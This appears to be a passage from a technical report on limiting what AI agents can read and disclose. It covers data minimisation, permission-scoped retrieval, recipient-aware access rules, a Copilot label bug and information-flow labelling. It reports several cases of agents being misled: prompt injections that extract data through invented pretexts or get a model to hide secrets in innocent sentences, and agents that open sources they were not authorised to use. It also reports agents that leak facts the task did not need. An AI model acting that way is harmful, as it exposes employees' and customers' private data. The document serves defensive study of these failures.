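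The task needs three fields, but the model has to read only one, the working hours, to choose a time. It then calls the calendar tool to invite "Address 1" on Wednesday at 10:00, and the program fills in the real address just before the invitation goes out.

The program deletes the other nine fields instead of replacing them with placeholders, because if the model wrote a salary placeholder into the invitation, the program might restore the real figure and send it. For the same reason, the program should restore an email address only in the address line.

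Even the working hours reveal something about the employee, since a short week may be due to illness or caring for a young child. A calendar service that returned only the free half-hours would reveal less.

### How contextual integrity guides the choice

A programmer can write a fixed rule for booking meetings, but for less routine tasks the minimiser needs a general way to decide which data to remove. Researchers mostly use Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared.

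Most people would accept the personnel department sending an employee's bank account number to the payroll company so that it can pay the employee. Changing any one of the five elements can make this flow inappropriate.

| Element changed | New version of the flow |
|---|---|
| Sender | A colleague who saw the number by accident sends it |
| Recipient | The number goes to someone arranging a meeting |
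| Subject | The number belongs to the employee's sister |
| Type | The department sends a medical diagnosis |
| Terms | The payroll company may also sell the number |

A minimiser can fill in the five elements for each field and drop the field if the resulting flow would be inappropriate. The recipient has to be whoever will see the agent's output, who may not be the person who gave the agent the task. The manager may be entitled to read the employee's performance rating, but the other people invited to the meeting may not be, and they can all read the invitation.

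Data minimisation requires a flow of information to be necessary for the task as well as appropriate. For example, colleagues may properly know an employee's job title, but an agent can book a meeting without it.

People don't always agree on these judgements. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) had at least five people compare pairs of edited messages and say which protected privacy better. For over half the pairs, fewer than four in five people agreed. Some benchmarks avoid the problem by having a language model judge each item from three points of view, ranging from very protective of privacy to unconcerned, and keeping only the items that get the same judgement from all three. Real records contain many of the disputed cases that these benchmarks leave out.

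### AirGapAgent

Google researchers described an early system of this kind in *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian et al., 2024). It is designed for a personal assistant that deals with outsiders, for example to book a restaurant table. The "air gap" separates the user's data from the model that talks to the outsider. It does not mean the system is disconnected from a network.

AirGapAgent uses two models. The first, called the minimiser, reads the user's task and all the user's data, and selects the data the task needs. The second model holds the conversation with the outsider and sees only the selected data, whereas an ordinary agent would answer with access to all of it. The minimiser does not receive the outsider's questions, so no question can enlarge the selection, however persuasive it is. If the restaurant has a genuine reason to ask for more, the system refers the request to the user.

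Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, using 20 synthetic people with up to 26 data fields each. In the attacks, the outsider invented circumstances that seemed to justify disclosing data. The table gives results for the easier part of the test, which used 20 fields and six tasks.

| Design | Needed information shared | Private information withheld, ordinary questions | Private information withheld, under attack |
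|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, single agent | 98.9% | 94.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4, single agent | 79.6% | 93.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4, AirGapAgent | 78.9% | 97.0% | 86.8% |

Without an attack, the separation improved Gemini Ultra's privacy by less than three percentage points and reduced its usefulness by ten. It helped mainly under attack, when the single agent revealed more than half of the private information.

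These results are old, and the test conditions favoured the system. The data came in labelled fields, unlike email threads or meeting minutes. Gemini Ultra also supplied the labels for what was appropriate to share, including one that allowed the assistant to tell a job interviewer about the user's holiday preferences. Being scored against its own labels probably helped Gemini Ultra's results.

### Whether agents can ignore what they don't need

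Irrelevant details need to be removed because models do not reliably ignore them. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) tested whether models leave out such details, using ten synthetic people with about 147 remembered facts each. The models had to write messages on a person's behalf to recipients such as a landlord or a bank. On average, a message needed about seven of the facts, and about 84 would have been inappropriate to include.

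With five attempts at every task, GPT-5 revealed 25.1% of the facts in at least one message where they did not belong, and its messages included only 56.6% of the facts they needed. GPT-4o revealed less (14.8%) but also included fewer of the needed facts (44.0%). Qwen-3 32B revealed 69.1% and included about the same share of needed facts as GPT-5. With one attempt per task, the share of facts GPT-5 had revealed rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40.

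The models often chose the right subject but included details the recipient didn't need. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and 14.3% of the financial facts it didn't need. A minimiser that sorts data only into broad categories such as "financial" would not have prevented this.

One of the *CIMemories* experiments provides unusually direct evidence for minimisation. When the researchers kept the needed facts constant and gradually added inappropriate ones, GPT-5's violations rose steadily while its completeness stayed the same. Removing the inappropriate facts should therefore reduce disclosure without making the messages worse, provided the minimiser can identify them. However, the experiment covered only five people, and *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that the released dataset lacks many of its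 labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. It also points out that many of the facts make sense only alongside others, so a minimiser that deletes one sentence can change the meaning of the next.

Newer models still have this problem. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including mail, documents and calendars. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. Running each task five times raised that share by 4 to 19 percentage points. In one example, a recruiter asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent included details from the candidate's background check.

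Credit card details leaked far less often (17.1%) than personal preferences (84.7%) or booking details (76.5%). Models seem to detect sensitive data more easily from its format than from its context.

Guo and colleagues wrote the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, so the leak rates are not estimates for ordinary use. But they also checked that the permitted facts were enough to complete every task, so a perfect minimiser could have prevented all of these leaks without blocking any of the tasks.

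Some capable models do withhold data the task does not need. *Capable but Careless* also used tests designed to provoke leaks. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked in 13.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% but leaked in 98.3%. The model with the second-lowest leakage rate, 18.8%, refused to act in 41.9% of scenarios, which is less useful than acting without leaking.

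### Comparing a filter with an instruction

An organisation could instead leave the data in place and tell the agent to be careful. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 246 tasks in working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and GitLab, a site for software projects. In one task, the agent had to comment on a code change using a chat between colleagues. It approved the change as asked, but also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence.

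The table gives the results for GPT-4o when it read the pages as text.

| Protection | Tasks completed | Tasks without a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o minimises the data first | 39.0% | 84.1% |
| Instruction with worked examples | 39.8% | 91.9% |
| A model checks the output | 37.4% | 84.6% |

Minimising the data first more than halved the leaks, but the instruction prevented more of them, with about the same drawbacks. The test included no attackers, so this may be weaker evidence against minimisation than it seems. An attacker may persuade an agent to ignore an instruction, as happened to the single agents in the AirGapAgent tests, but the agent can't reveal data it doesn't have. The filter was also just GPT-4o with a prompt.

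*Minim* (2026) suggests that a model trained to remove unneeded data leaves less sensitive content behind than general models prompted to do the same. Its local minimiser kept about 12% of the elements on a page and scored 0.101 for leftover sensitive content the task didn't need, where lower is better. The prompted general models scored between 0.194 and 0.312, although they kept slightly more of the useful content.

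There is some evidence that a model is better at judging whether to disclose data when it is asked only that question. When Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly whether it should share the sensitive items, it scored 91.5% for privacy, compared with about 64% when it carried out the tasks. The paper compares 91.5% with 45.5%, but 45.5% is the agent's completion rate, so this looks like a mistake. Using the privacy scores from the main results, the gap is large for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and small for GPT-4 Turbo, while both Llama models scored higher when carrying out the tasks.

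### How much can be removed

Zhou and colleagues measured how much personal detail a prompt can lose before the answer gets worse. Their method can keep each detail, replace it with something more general ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or delete it. It looks for the choice of actions a that solves

maximise Priv(τ(x, a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x, a)))) ≥ γ.

Here x is the original prompt, τ applies the chosen actions to it, F is the model that answers, and R puts the original values back into the answer. Priv measures privacy, Util measures the quality of the restored answer, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality.

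With eight sensitive details, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 versions of the prompt, so the method tries to avoid testing them all. It first tests each detail separately and keeps those the answer needs. It then deletes all the others where possible and relaxes one choice at a time, trying the most private versions first, until an answer is good enough.

GPT-5 could handle everyday requests with 85.7% of the details removed, and needed only 5.7% in their original form. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, could do without only 19.3% of the details, while a larger version with seven billion parameters could do without 69.9%. Zhou and colleagues find the low figure acceptable because small models often run on the user's own device. That does little to help an organisation worried about internal leaks, because the unauthorised reader may be a colleague.

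The search is more useful as a benchmark than as a working filter because, for everyday requests, it compares the answer to each shortened prompt with the answer to the full prompt, so the model has to see everything first. A practical minimiser has to predict what the task needs. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models on this and found that they mostly kept too much, often generalising details they could have deleted.

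### When nobody knows what the task needs

AirGapAgent depends heavily on a precise description of the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only the task's general area, such as "health care", the share of private information it withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. For a task about film recommendations, the share fell from 95.7% to 50.0%.

Many office requests are about that vague. An agent summarising project X can't tell whether the minutes matter until it has opened them. In *Capable but Careless*, 75 of the 117 scenarios involved vague requests. The minimiser could start with very little data and ask the user for more, as AirGapAgent does, but users who are asked often may start approving requests without reading them.

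### When the minimiser makes mistakes

A language model used as a minimiser can misjudge whether the task needs a field, and Bagdasarian and colleagues acknowledge that their design offers no formal guarantee. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that adapting a model for other work can worsen this judgement, even when the further training looks harmless. A model trained to be more helpful might, for example, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

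Planted text could mislead the minimiser too. AirGapAgent assumes that the user's own data is trustworthy, but an organisation's files include documents from suppliers and strangers. For structured records, a simple program that copies fixed fields avoids this risk, because it doesn't interpret what it copies. Free text usually needs a model to read it, so the organisation should at least give that model no tools and no way to send messages.

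### When the remaining text gives the answer away

Deleting a field doesn't always hide its value. In the AirGapAgent tests, the minimiser withheld the user's gender in 73% of the attacks where it was private, but in open-ended answers the agent declined to state it in only 39%. The agent could guess the gender from other fields, such as an email address that contains a first name. The tests counted wrong guesses as failures, so the remaining 61% overstates how often the agent revealed the user's actual gender.

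Zhou and colleagues had two other models try to recover the hidden details from the minimised text. Depending on the dataset, the models recovered 2.7% to 7.7% of the deleted details and 5.6% to 14.9% of the generalised ones. Deletion is therefore safer where the task allows it. However, those models saw only a single message. An agent with more files to search could combine what remains in the message with other documents.

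### When the minimiser removes too much

Removing data can make an agent less useful as well as less likely to leak, and most of the tests show this trade-off to some degree. Instructions to be discreet have the same effect. When Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, the share of cases with a disclosure fell from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the share of needed facts it passed on fell from 93.0% to 81.0%. When they asked it to consider the roles of sender and recipient, as contextual integrity suggests, it disclosed sensitive information in 22.1% of cases and passed on 84.9% of the needed facts. The trade-off may be avoidable, because three simple measures tested for *Capable but Careless* reduced leakage by 33 to 36 points among agents that attempted the task and also made them more useful.

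Removing too much data can also lead to leaks. *GapLeak* (2026) studied web agents that lacked a piece of information they needed. To fill the gap, they searched more sensitive sources that they could reach but were not authorised to use, and misleading guidance on a website then got them to disclose what they found. Telling the agents to use only what they needed reduced this only partly, and they completed fewer tasks.

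The meeting example has the same weakness. If the program passes on three fields but the agent still has a tool that opens the full personnel record, the agent can read the other nine with one tool call. An agent that can't find a free time might open the record to look for another way to contact the employee, and also read the sick leave and the salary.

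## Matching what the agent may read to who will see its answer

An organisation has to limit which documents can reach an agent's context to keep the agent from opening the full personnel record. Context scoping sets that limit according to who is asking, what the task is and who will see the result. It works on whole documents, so it is cruder than removing fields, but it is easier to enforce because organisations already keep lists of who may read what.

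### Relevance and authorisation

Many retrieval systems turn the request and every stored passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's. Others count matching words, and some combine the two methods. None of these methods accounts for who may read a passage, so a passage from a confidential file comes first if it is the most relevant.

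Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorisation gap. To close it, they add a condition to the search. For a query q from a user u, the system should return only

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}.

Here D is the collection of documents, θ is the lowest acceptable relevance score, and P is the organisation's permission rule. The search leaves out any document the user isn't allowed to read, however relevant it is.

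The researchers, from the software company Red Hat, tested this on 300 synthetic documents belonging to finance, engineering and legal groups that shared one system. They ran 300 probes in which a user from one group asked about another group's documents. Without the permission condition, 98% to 100% of the probes returned at least one passage the user had no right to see; with it, none did. The probes asked for exactly that material, so the high rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use. Another 90 probes contained prompt injections, and these also failed, because the database applies the same rule whatever the request says. The condition added about 19 milliseconds to a process that takes several seconds.

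The timing of the permission check affects what the user can find. Some systems fetch the five most relevant passages, then discard any that the user isn't allowed to read. In a large collection, all five can be forbidden, leaving the user with nothing. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, a system of this kind found all the passages it should have in a collection of 100, but almost none in a collection of 50,000. A database that checks permissions during the search avoids this problem.

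Late checks may also be less safe. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, cites Namboothiri's finding that fetching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks with late filtering. The two studies may have counted different things, since a forbidden passage can leave the database without reaching the model or the user.

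### Whose permissions limit the search

The permission rule needs an account to check. The choice of account determines how much the agent can read.

| Account the agent uses | What it can read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Service account with broad access | Everything any of its users might need | Anyone who can use the agent may reach all of it |
| The user's own account | Everything the user may open | This is usually far more than one task needs |
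| Short-lived permission for one task | Selected documents or folders, until the task ends | Someone has to work out what the task needs |

A broad service account is convenient because it lets the agent open almost any file, but it creates the confused deputy problem. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings but needs only those of the person asking.

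Copilot uses the user's own account, and an August 2026 update to Microsoft's documentation keeps that rule, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*. This prevents the help-desk leak, but Copilot can still read folders that were carelessly shared with the user.

The agencies recommend going further by using credentials that expire when a job is complete and narrowing privileges for each part of the job. This applies the principle of least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. An agent summarising project X might get read access to only the project folder for ten minutes, even if the employee who asked can open thousands of other files. Planted text could not then make the agent read the salary records.

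The system should also check permissions at every request. In one scenario from the guidance, an agent that handles support tickets keeps relying on permission decisions made at startup. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can then use account functions that should have required a new check.

Like data minimisation, temporary permissions require someone or something to predict what the task needs, but choosing a folder is usually easier than choosing individual fields. If the system enforces both the temporary permissions and the user's own, a mistake can't give the agent more access than the user has.

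### Checking everyone who will see the answer

Even a perfect check of the asker's permissions is not enough if other people will read the answer. A manager may ask for an update to send to her team, an employee may ask for a reply to a supplier, or an agent may add a paragraph to a document that fifty people can open.

In the position paper *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) argue that the system should check the permissions of everyone involved before it gives the model any retrieved text. For an email reply, the employee, the original sender and anyone copied in must all have access to that text. For a shared document, everyone who can read the document must also have access to the retrieved text.

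Write A(D) for the set of people on document D's access control list. An output built from documents D₁ to Dₖ may go to a set of recipients R only if

R ⊆ A(D₁) ∩ A(D₂) ∩ … ∩ A(Dₖ).

The symbol ∩ keeps only the people who are on every list, and ⊆ means that all the recipients must be among them. R includes the person who made the request.

If a document fails this test, the system can prompt for explicit consent to use it when an employee will approve the draft. When the agent sends messages by itself, the system leaves the document out of the context.

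Asking for consent before the model reads a document is safer than only having the employee review the finished draft. Bhatt and colleagues show that planted text can lead a model to disguise a confidential fact in an innocent-looking sentence, which a reviewer may well approve. Filters for sensitive content can miss it too. If consent is refused, the document stays out of the model's context, so the model can't disguise facts from it.

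The paper doesn't report any tests of this rule for retrieval, so the case for it is mainly logical. If the lists are correct and the software enforces them, nobody receives text from a retrieved document they aren't allowed to open.

### A project update for four people

Project X has a status report, a budget and a supplier contract. Four employees work on it, with the following access.

| Employee | Status report | Budget | Supplier contract |
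|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | Yes |

The project manager asks the agent to write an update. If nobody else will read it, the agent may use all three documents. She can also send that version to the accountant, because they are both on all three lists. If she adds the engineer, the agent may no longer use the contract. If she then adds the lawyer, it may not use the budget either, which leaves only the status report.

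A system that checked only the project manager's permissions would let the agent read all three documents every time. The agent might then mention a penalty clause from the contract to explain why a deadline matters, and the engineer would learn about the clause.

She could ask for two updates instead, a full one for the accountant and a shorter one for everybody else. That preserves more information, but the agent has to write each version in a separate context. Otherwise, details from the contract could leak into the short version.

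The same problem arises when she doesn't name the recipients at the start. She might ask a question for her own use, read the answer and then tell the agent to send it to the team. By then the contract is in the context. Arceo and Narsing warn that long conversations accumulate material this way if the system doesn't recheck permissions at each turn. The safest solution is to start a new context containing only the status report and write the update again.

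### The cost of adding recipients

Adding a recipient can never increase the number of documents the agent may use, and often reduces it. If each of 1,000 documents were open to a random 60% of staff, one person could read about 600 of them. Two people would have about 360 in common, and five people only about 78. In practice, members of a team tend to have access to the same files, so an agent writing an update for one team should be able to use more documents than this calculation suggests.

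The rule hinders the agent more when it writes to outsiders. A customer usually can't open any of the company's internal files, so under a strict version of the rule, an agent replying to a customer could use little besides their earlier correspondence and public material. Many useful replies contain something from an internal file, such as a delivery date, and the employee would have to consent each time the agent included it.

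Bhatt and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for models trained on a company's documents. Under their rule, a person may use a model only if they may read every document it was trained on. A model for the whole company could then be trained only on documents open to everyone, and one trained on specialist files might have very few permitted users.

One compromise is to find a group of people and a set of documents such that everyone in the group may read everything in the set. Finding the largest such combination is computationally hard, and exact methods can take far too long for a big company. A shortcut is to start with the people on each distinct access control list, collect all the documents they may read, and add anyone else who may read all of those documents. The largest combination found this way is kept. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets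 companies train models on their own documents.

Permissions also change over time. An agent may file an update in a folder whose members are all allowed to read it, and someone without access to the source documents may join a month later. Bhatt and colleagues leave changing and incorrect permission lists to future work.

### When every document is permitted but the conclusion is not

The rule can permit too much as well as too little. It would not have stopped the Lowmere leak, because the purchasing manager is on the access control lists of all three documents. Only twelve people are allowed to know about the acquisition, but no document lists them, so the software cannot check whether she is one of them.

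Bhatt and colleagues write that their design "provably protects confidentiality". The claim is reasonable for the contents of each document, but it doesn't cover what a model can infer from several of them.

Limiting the agent's access to what the task required would have protected this secret better. To renew a supply contract, the agent needs the old contract and the order history, but not the finance director's travel. With access to only the purchasing files, it would have seen at most the invoice, which alone is weak evidence of a takeover. But this protection depends partly on luck, because an assistant planning desks and travel for the same month might need both the calendar and the staffing note.

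### Permission checks and learned filters

Access control lists are often out of date, and they don't set permissions for individual paragraphs within a document. Some developers therefore use a language model to judge whether a person should receive an answer. Liu and colleagues compared this approach with exact permission checks, which follow fixed rules and always give the same result for the same data.

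Exact checks did better where the permission data was clean. In an experiment by Budigi and Sirigiri that the survey cites, enforcing permissions inside the database reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. Filters that inferred permissions from ordinary language let some material through. The share of relevant cases that one confidentiality filter caught fell to 74.35% when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

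*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter in which a language model checks each question against a plain-language description of the user's role, and the system adds the role to the search. After the model writes an answer, a separate program checks it against the retrieved text, and the language model decides again whether the role may see it. An administrator can change a role by rewriting its description, without relabelling documents or training a new model.

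Company data with known permissions is hard to obtain, so the researchers used 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons. Each type of character could read only its own spells. The correct response was to block 261 of the 389 test questions and answer the other 128. The table compares ARBITER with an exact match between the user's role and the spell's label. Both used the language model Qwen2.5-14B to write the answers. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

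| Result | ARBITER | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 85% | 91% |
| F1 score (balances missed and mistaken blocks) | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Forbidden questions that got through | About 9% | About 2% |
| Permitted questions blocked or unanswered | About 28% | About 25% |

Both systems failed on about a quarter of the permitted questions, so they differ mainly in how often they let forbidden material through. Lorenzo and colleagues trace the exact match's mistakes to other parts of the system. Sometimes the search missed the right document. At other times, the model answered from what it had learned about the game in training, so withholding the document made no difference. A general model is much less likely to know a company's private files, so this test probably understates how well exact checks would work on those files.

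The four models tested were also small, and larger ones might judge roles better. The versions whose size the paper gives have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Lorenzo and colleagues acknowledge that ARBITER is not yet ready for deployment.

Exact checks also depend on correct permission data. Liu and colleagues cite Thornton's finding that some retrieval defences became vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents had wrong labels. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the literature as a whole. Of the 118 papers, 108 reported that their defence improved protection, but only 11 let an attacker adapt over several queries, and only 16 considered a user with legitimate access.

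It therefore makes sense to let exact permissions set the outer limit and use a learned filter only to narrow it. If the filter then wrongly approves a document, the reader at least has permission to open it. If the filter can also grant access, each such mistake is a possible leak.

### The Copilot label fault

Exact rules can also fail because of an ordinary programming error. Many companies label files and emails to record how sensitive the data is and who may receive it. Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive content in files, messages or traffic and blocks or reports it. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can write a DLP policy that stops Copilot from processing anything labelled "Confidential", even if the user may read it.

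In early 2026 Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails despite such policies. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers noticed the fault on 21 January. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February. Inboxes were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. However, replies in Sent Items often quote the emails they answer.

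After the fix, the site's author tested the policy with a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The policy worked as designed, but the reply still confirmed that an email about the project existed.

Microsoft told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. It said its access controls had remained intact, but Copilot had not excluded protected content as designed. The claim that nobody gained unauthorised access is plausible, because the user had written the emails and they were in the user's own folders.

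But it only addresses whether the person asking could read the email. Companies write these policies to keep confidential text out of the context, because it might end up in an answer meant for someone else. For example, a manager who had drafted a confidential email about redundancies could have asked Copilot to summarise her week for the team. The summary might have mentioned the redundancies, even though Copilot had read only her own mail. None of the reports describes such a case, so the fault was a failure of context scoping but not a proven leak.

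The fault also shows why companies need to test these rules. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros says that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so checking that folder seems like an easy test. Companies could run a similar check themselves by placing a harmless labelled message in every folder and asking Copilot about it after each update.

Microsoft has since added more ways to limit the context. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, describes a setting from August that keeps external or untrusted emails out of the material Copilot uses to answer. This addresses the first step of EchoLeak, where Copilot read a stranger's message alongside the company's files. The setting is off by default, and staff who rely on Copilot to summarise customers' emails may not want it on. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days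 to Start Working*, found that new policies, including this one, were slow to take effect, so administrators shouldn't assume a rule works as soon as they save it.

Labels protect only the documents that have them. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a control that would keep unlabeled sensitive items out of answers from its Cowork agent, and expects to release it in January 2027. The control will rely on an earlier classification of the files, so its value will depend on how much sensitive material that classification finds. Administrators can already use a setting called Restricted Content Discovery to hide entire document sites from Copilot without having to assess individual files.

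### Broad access and the agencies' advice

The six agencies' May 2026 guidance is stricter. It says organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise containing risk over efficiency gains.

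Taken literally, this advice rules out many of the things companies buy agents to do, such as answering questions about contracts or preparing a manager for a staff meeting. Microsoft says Copilot's value comes from connecting a model to an organisation's emails, chats, documents and calendars. The measurements by Suresh and colleagues support this, since their agent did far better with repeated searches than with a single one. Letting an agent read only harmless documents leaves it little to leak but also stops it from answering many of the questions that take staff the most time.

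Governments don't seem to follow the advice literally either. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May, the same day the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on classified networks. The US National Security Agency, one of the guidance's six authors, is part of the Pentagon. The agreements don't strictly contradict the guidance, because they needn't give any agent broad access, but work on a classified network is hard to describe as non-sensitive.

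A ban can also fail if staff ignore it. ITPro cites a report by the security company Netskope that almost a third of workers already use AI covertly at work, though Netskope has an interest in this finding because it sells products that address the problem. An employee who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot bypasses the company's permission checks, so an approved agent with narrow access may be safer than a ban that people evade.

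The advice against broad access is easier to follow than the advice against sensitive tasks. A company can index all its records for search and still give the agent only the documents that the task requires and that every recipient may read. The agencies also recommend introducing agents in stages and widening their access only as tests justify it. The purchasing manager's agent could start with contracts and orders, and the company could add the travel calendar only if the agent's answers are too poor without it.

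## Tracking labels and checking each release

An agent that reads the supplier contract for the accountant can later reuse it in an answer to the engineer, and limits on what the agent may read do not prevent this. Information-flow control can prevent it by labeling each piece of data, and anything made from it, and checking the label before anything leaves the agent.

### How labels combine

The simplest labels are levels in a fixed order, such as public, internal and secret. When a program makes something new from several sources, the result takes the most restrictive of their labels. If z is made from x and y, then

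ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y).

Here ℓ is the label, and ⊔, the join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both of the labels it combines. A summary of a public document and a secret one is therefore labeled secret, even if every sentence in it comes from the public one.

In the early 1970s David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned the US military's classification rules into a mathematical model. In the Bell-LaPadula model, users can't read anything above their own level, and a program working at one level can't write to a lower one. The second rule exists because the military might trust a cleared officer not to copy secrets into a public file, but can't trust every program the officer runs. For files, this rule solves part of Lampson's confinement problem.

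Three levels are too coarse for most companies, where a secret may belong to a dozen people. A label can instead be the set of people who may read the data, which can come from an access control list. The join of two labels is then the intersection of their sets, as in Bhatt and colleagues' rule for retrieval. Here, though, the resulting label stays attached to whatever the agent writes.

Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. Anything made from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted, so a system can stop an agent from making a payment after it reads a stranger's email.

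### An agent that reads three documents

Suppose a customer of the manufacturer asks the sales agent for a price and a delivery date. The agent opens three documents in turn, and after each one its context takes the strictest label so far.

| Document opened | Its label | Label of the context afterwards | Who may receive the agent's next message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published price list | Public | Public | Anyone |
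| Delivery schedule | Internal | Internal | Any employee |
| Board memo about Lowmere | Secret | Secret | The 12 people who may know about the deal |

After opening the price list, the agent can quote the price to the customer. Once it opens the schedule, it can't send the customer anything, even the price. After it opens the memo, it can't tell a warehouse colleague when the order is due. The price is still public, but the system can't determine which parts of the context influenced a sentence, so it has to assume that all of them did.

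The order of the steps matters because the rule allows the agent to send the price before opening the schedule. The agent could also start again in a fresh context with only the price list.

The label has to outlast the conversation, or the agent could save a secret in a note and read it back the next day as ordinary text. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command-line program for agents that stores a label with each file. When a later command reads the file, the program combines that label with those of the command's other inputs. Each file has only one label, so a single secret line marks the whole file as secret. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that keeps labels from one user request to the next and checks each item before displaying it.

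### Label creep

A context's label can get stricter but never looser under these rules. *APPA* (2026) states formally that each thing an agent reads either leaves the set of permitted readers unchanged or shrinks it. As a result, more and more of a system's data ends up with the strictest label, which is called label creep.

Under Clark Weissman's "high-water mark" rule of 1969, a file took on the highest classification level of any file its user had open. If someone writing a confidential report looked up a word in an unclassified dictionary, the dictionary became confidential. A colleague who then used it while writing a secret report made it secret, and so on up to top secret.

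Language models make label creep worse because they mix everything they read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that, for now, the only safe assumption is that an output carries the labels of all the model's inputs. Researchers are trying to be more precise, for example by removing an input and measuring how much the agent's behaviour changes. If a document made no difference to an answer, the system could perhaps drop its label, but these estimates are less certain than the strict rule.

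Dividing the work between agents helps to some extent, because an agent that never sees the secret keeps its looser label. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a simulation that used no language model. Each task had up to 20 linked tool calls, some of which brought in sensitive data. The simulation tracked the share of calls that carried the sensitive label, since a strict policy might block those calls.

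With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing all messages through a central coordinator raised that share by about five percentage points compared with direct links between the agents that needed them, and arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about three. Using more agents reduced the spread of sensitive labels, but if every agent can message every other, going from five agents to 20 raises the number of links to watch from 10 to 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the spread. None of these designs stopped labels from creeping upward, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to lower them.

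Deliberately lowering a label is called declassification, and every organisation needs to do it. The press release announcing the purchase of Lowmere will draw on secret documents, and the customer's delivery date comes from an internal schedule. If labels could only rise, neither could ever be released. The difficulty is deciding who or what may lower a label.

### FIDES and CaMeL

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that labels every message, tool result and tool argument. A program outside the model checks the labels before each tool call. When data would tighten the context's label, FIDES slows label creep by storing the data in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name.

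Suppose a user asks FIDES to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model calls the mail tool and gets back a variable, which it passes to a second, "quarantined" model that can read the emails but has no tools. The summary comes back as another variable, and the planning model calls the messaging tool to send that variable's contents. Because the planning model never reads the emails, an instruction planted in one of them can't change who receives the summary, though it could still distort the summary itself.

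Costa and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted instructions. The injection counts below exclude cases they found the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The completion rates without attacks are simple averages of the paper's figures for the four kinds of task.

| System | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
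| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 50% |

The label checks stopped every attack but halved the ordinary agent's usefulness. Hiding data in variables recovered about eight percentage points of that loss. With o1, a model better at planning, FIDES scored 16 points higher than an ordinary agent under the same checks. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle variables even better.

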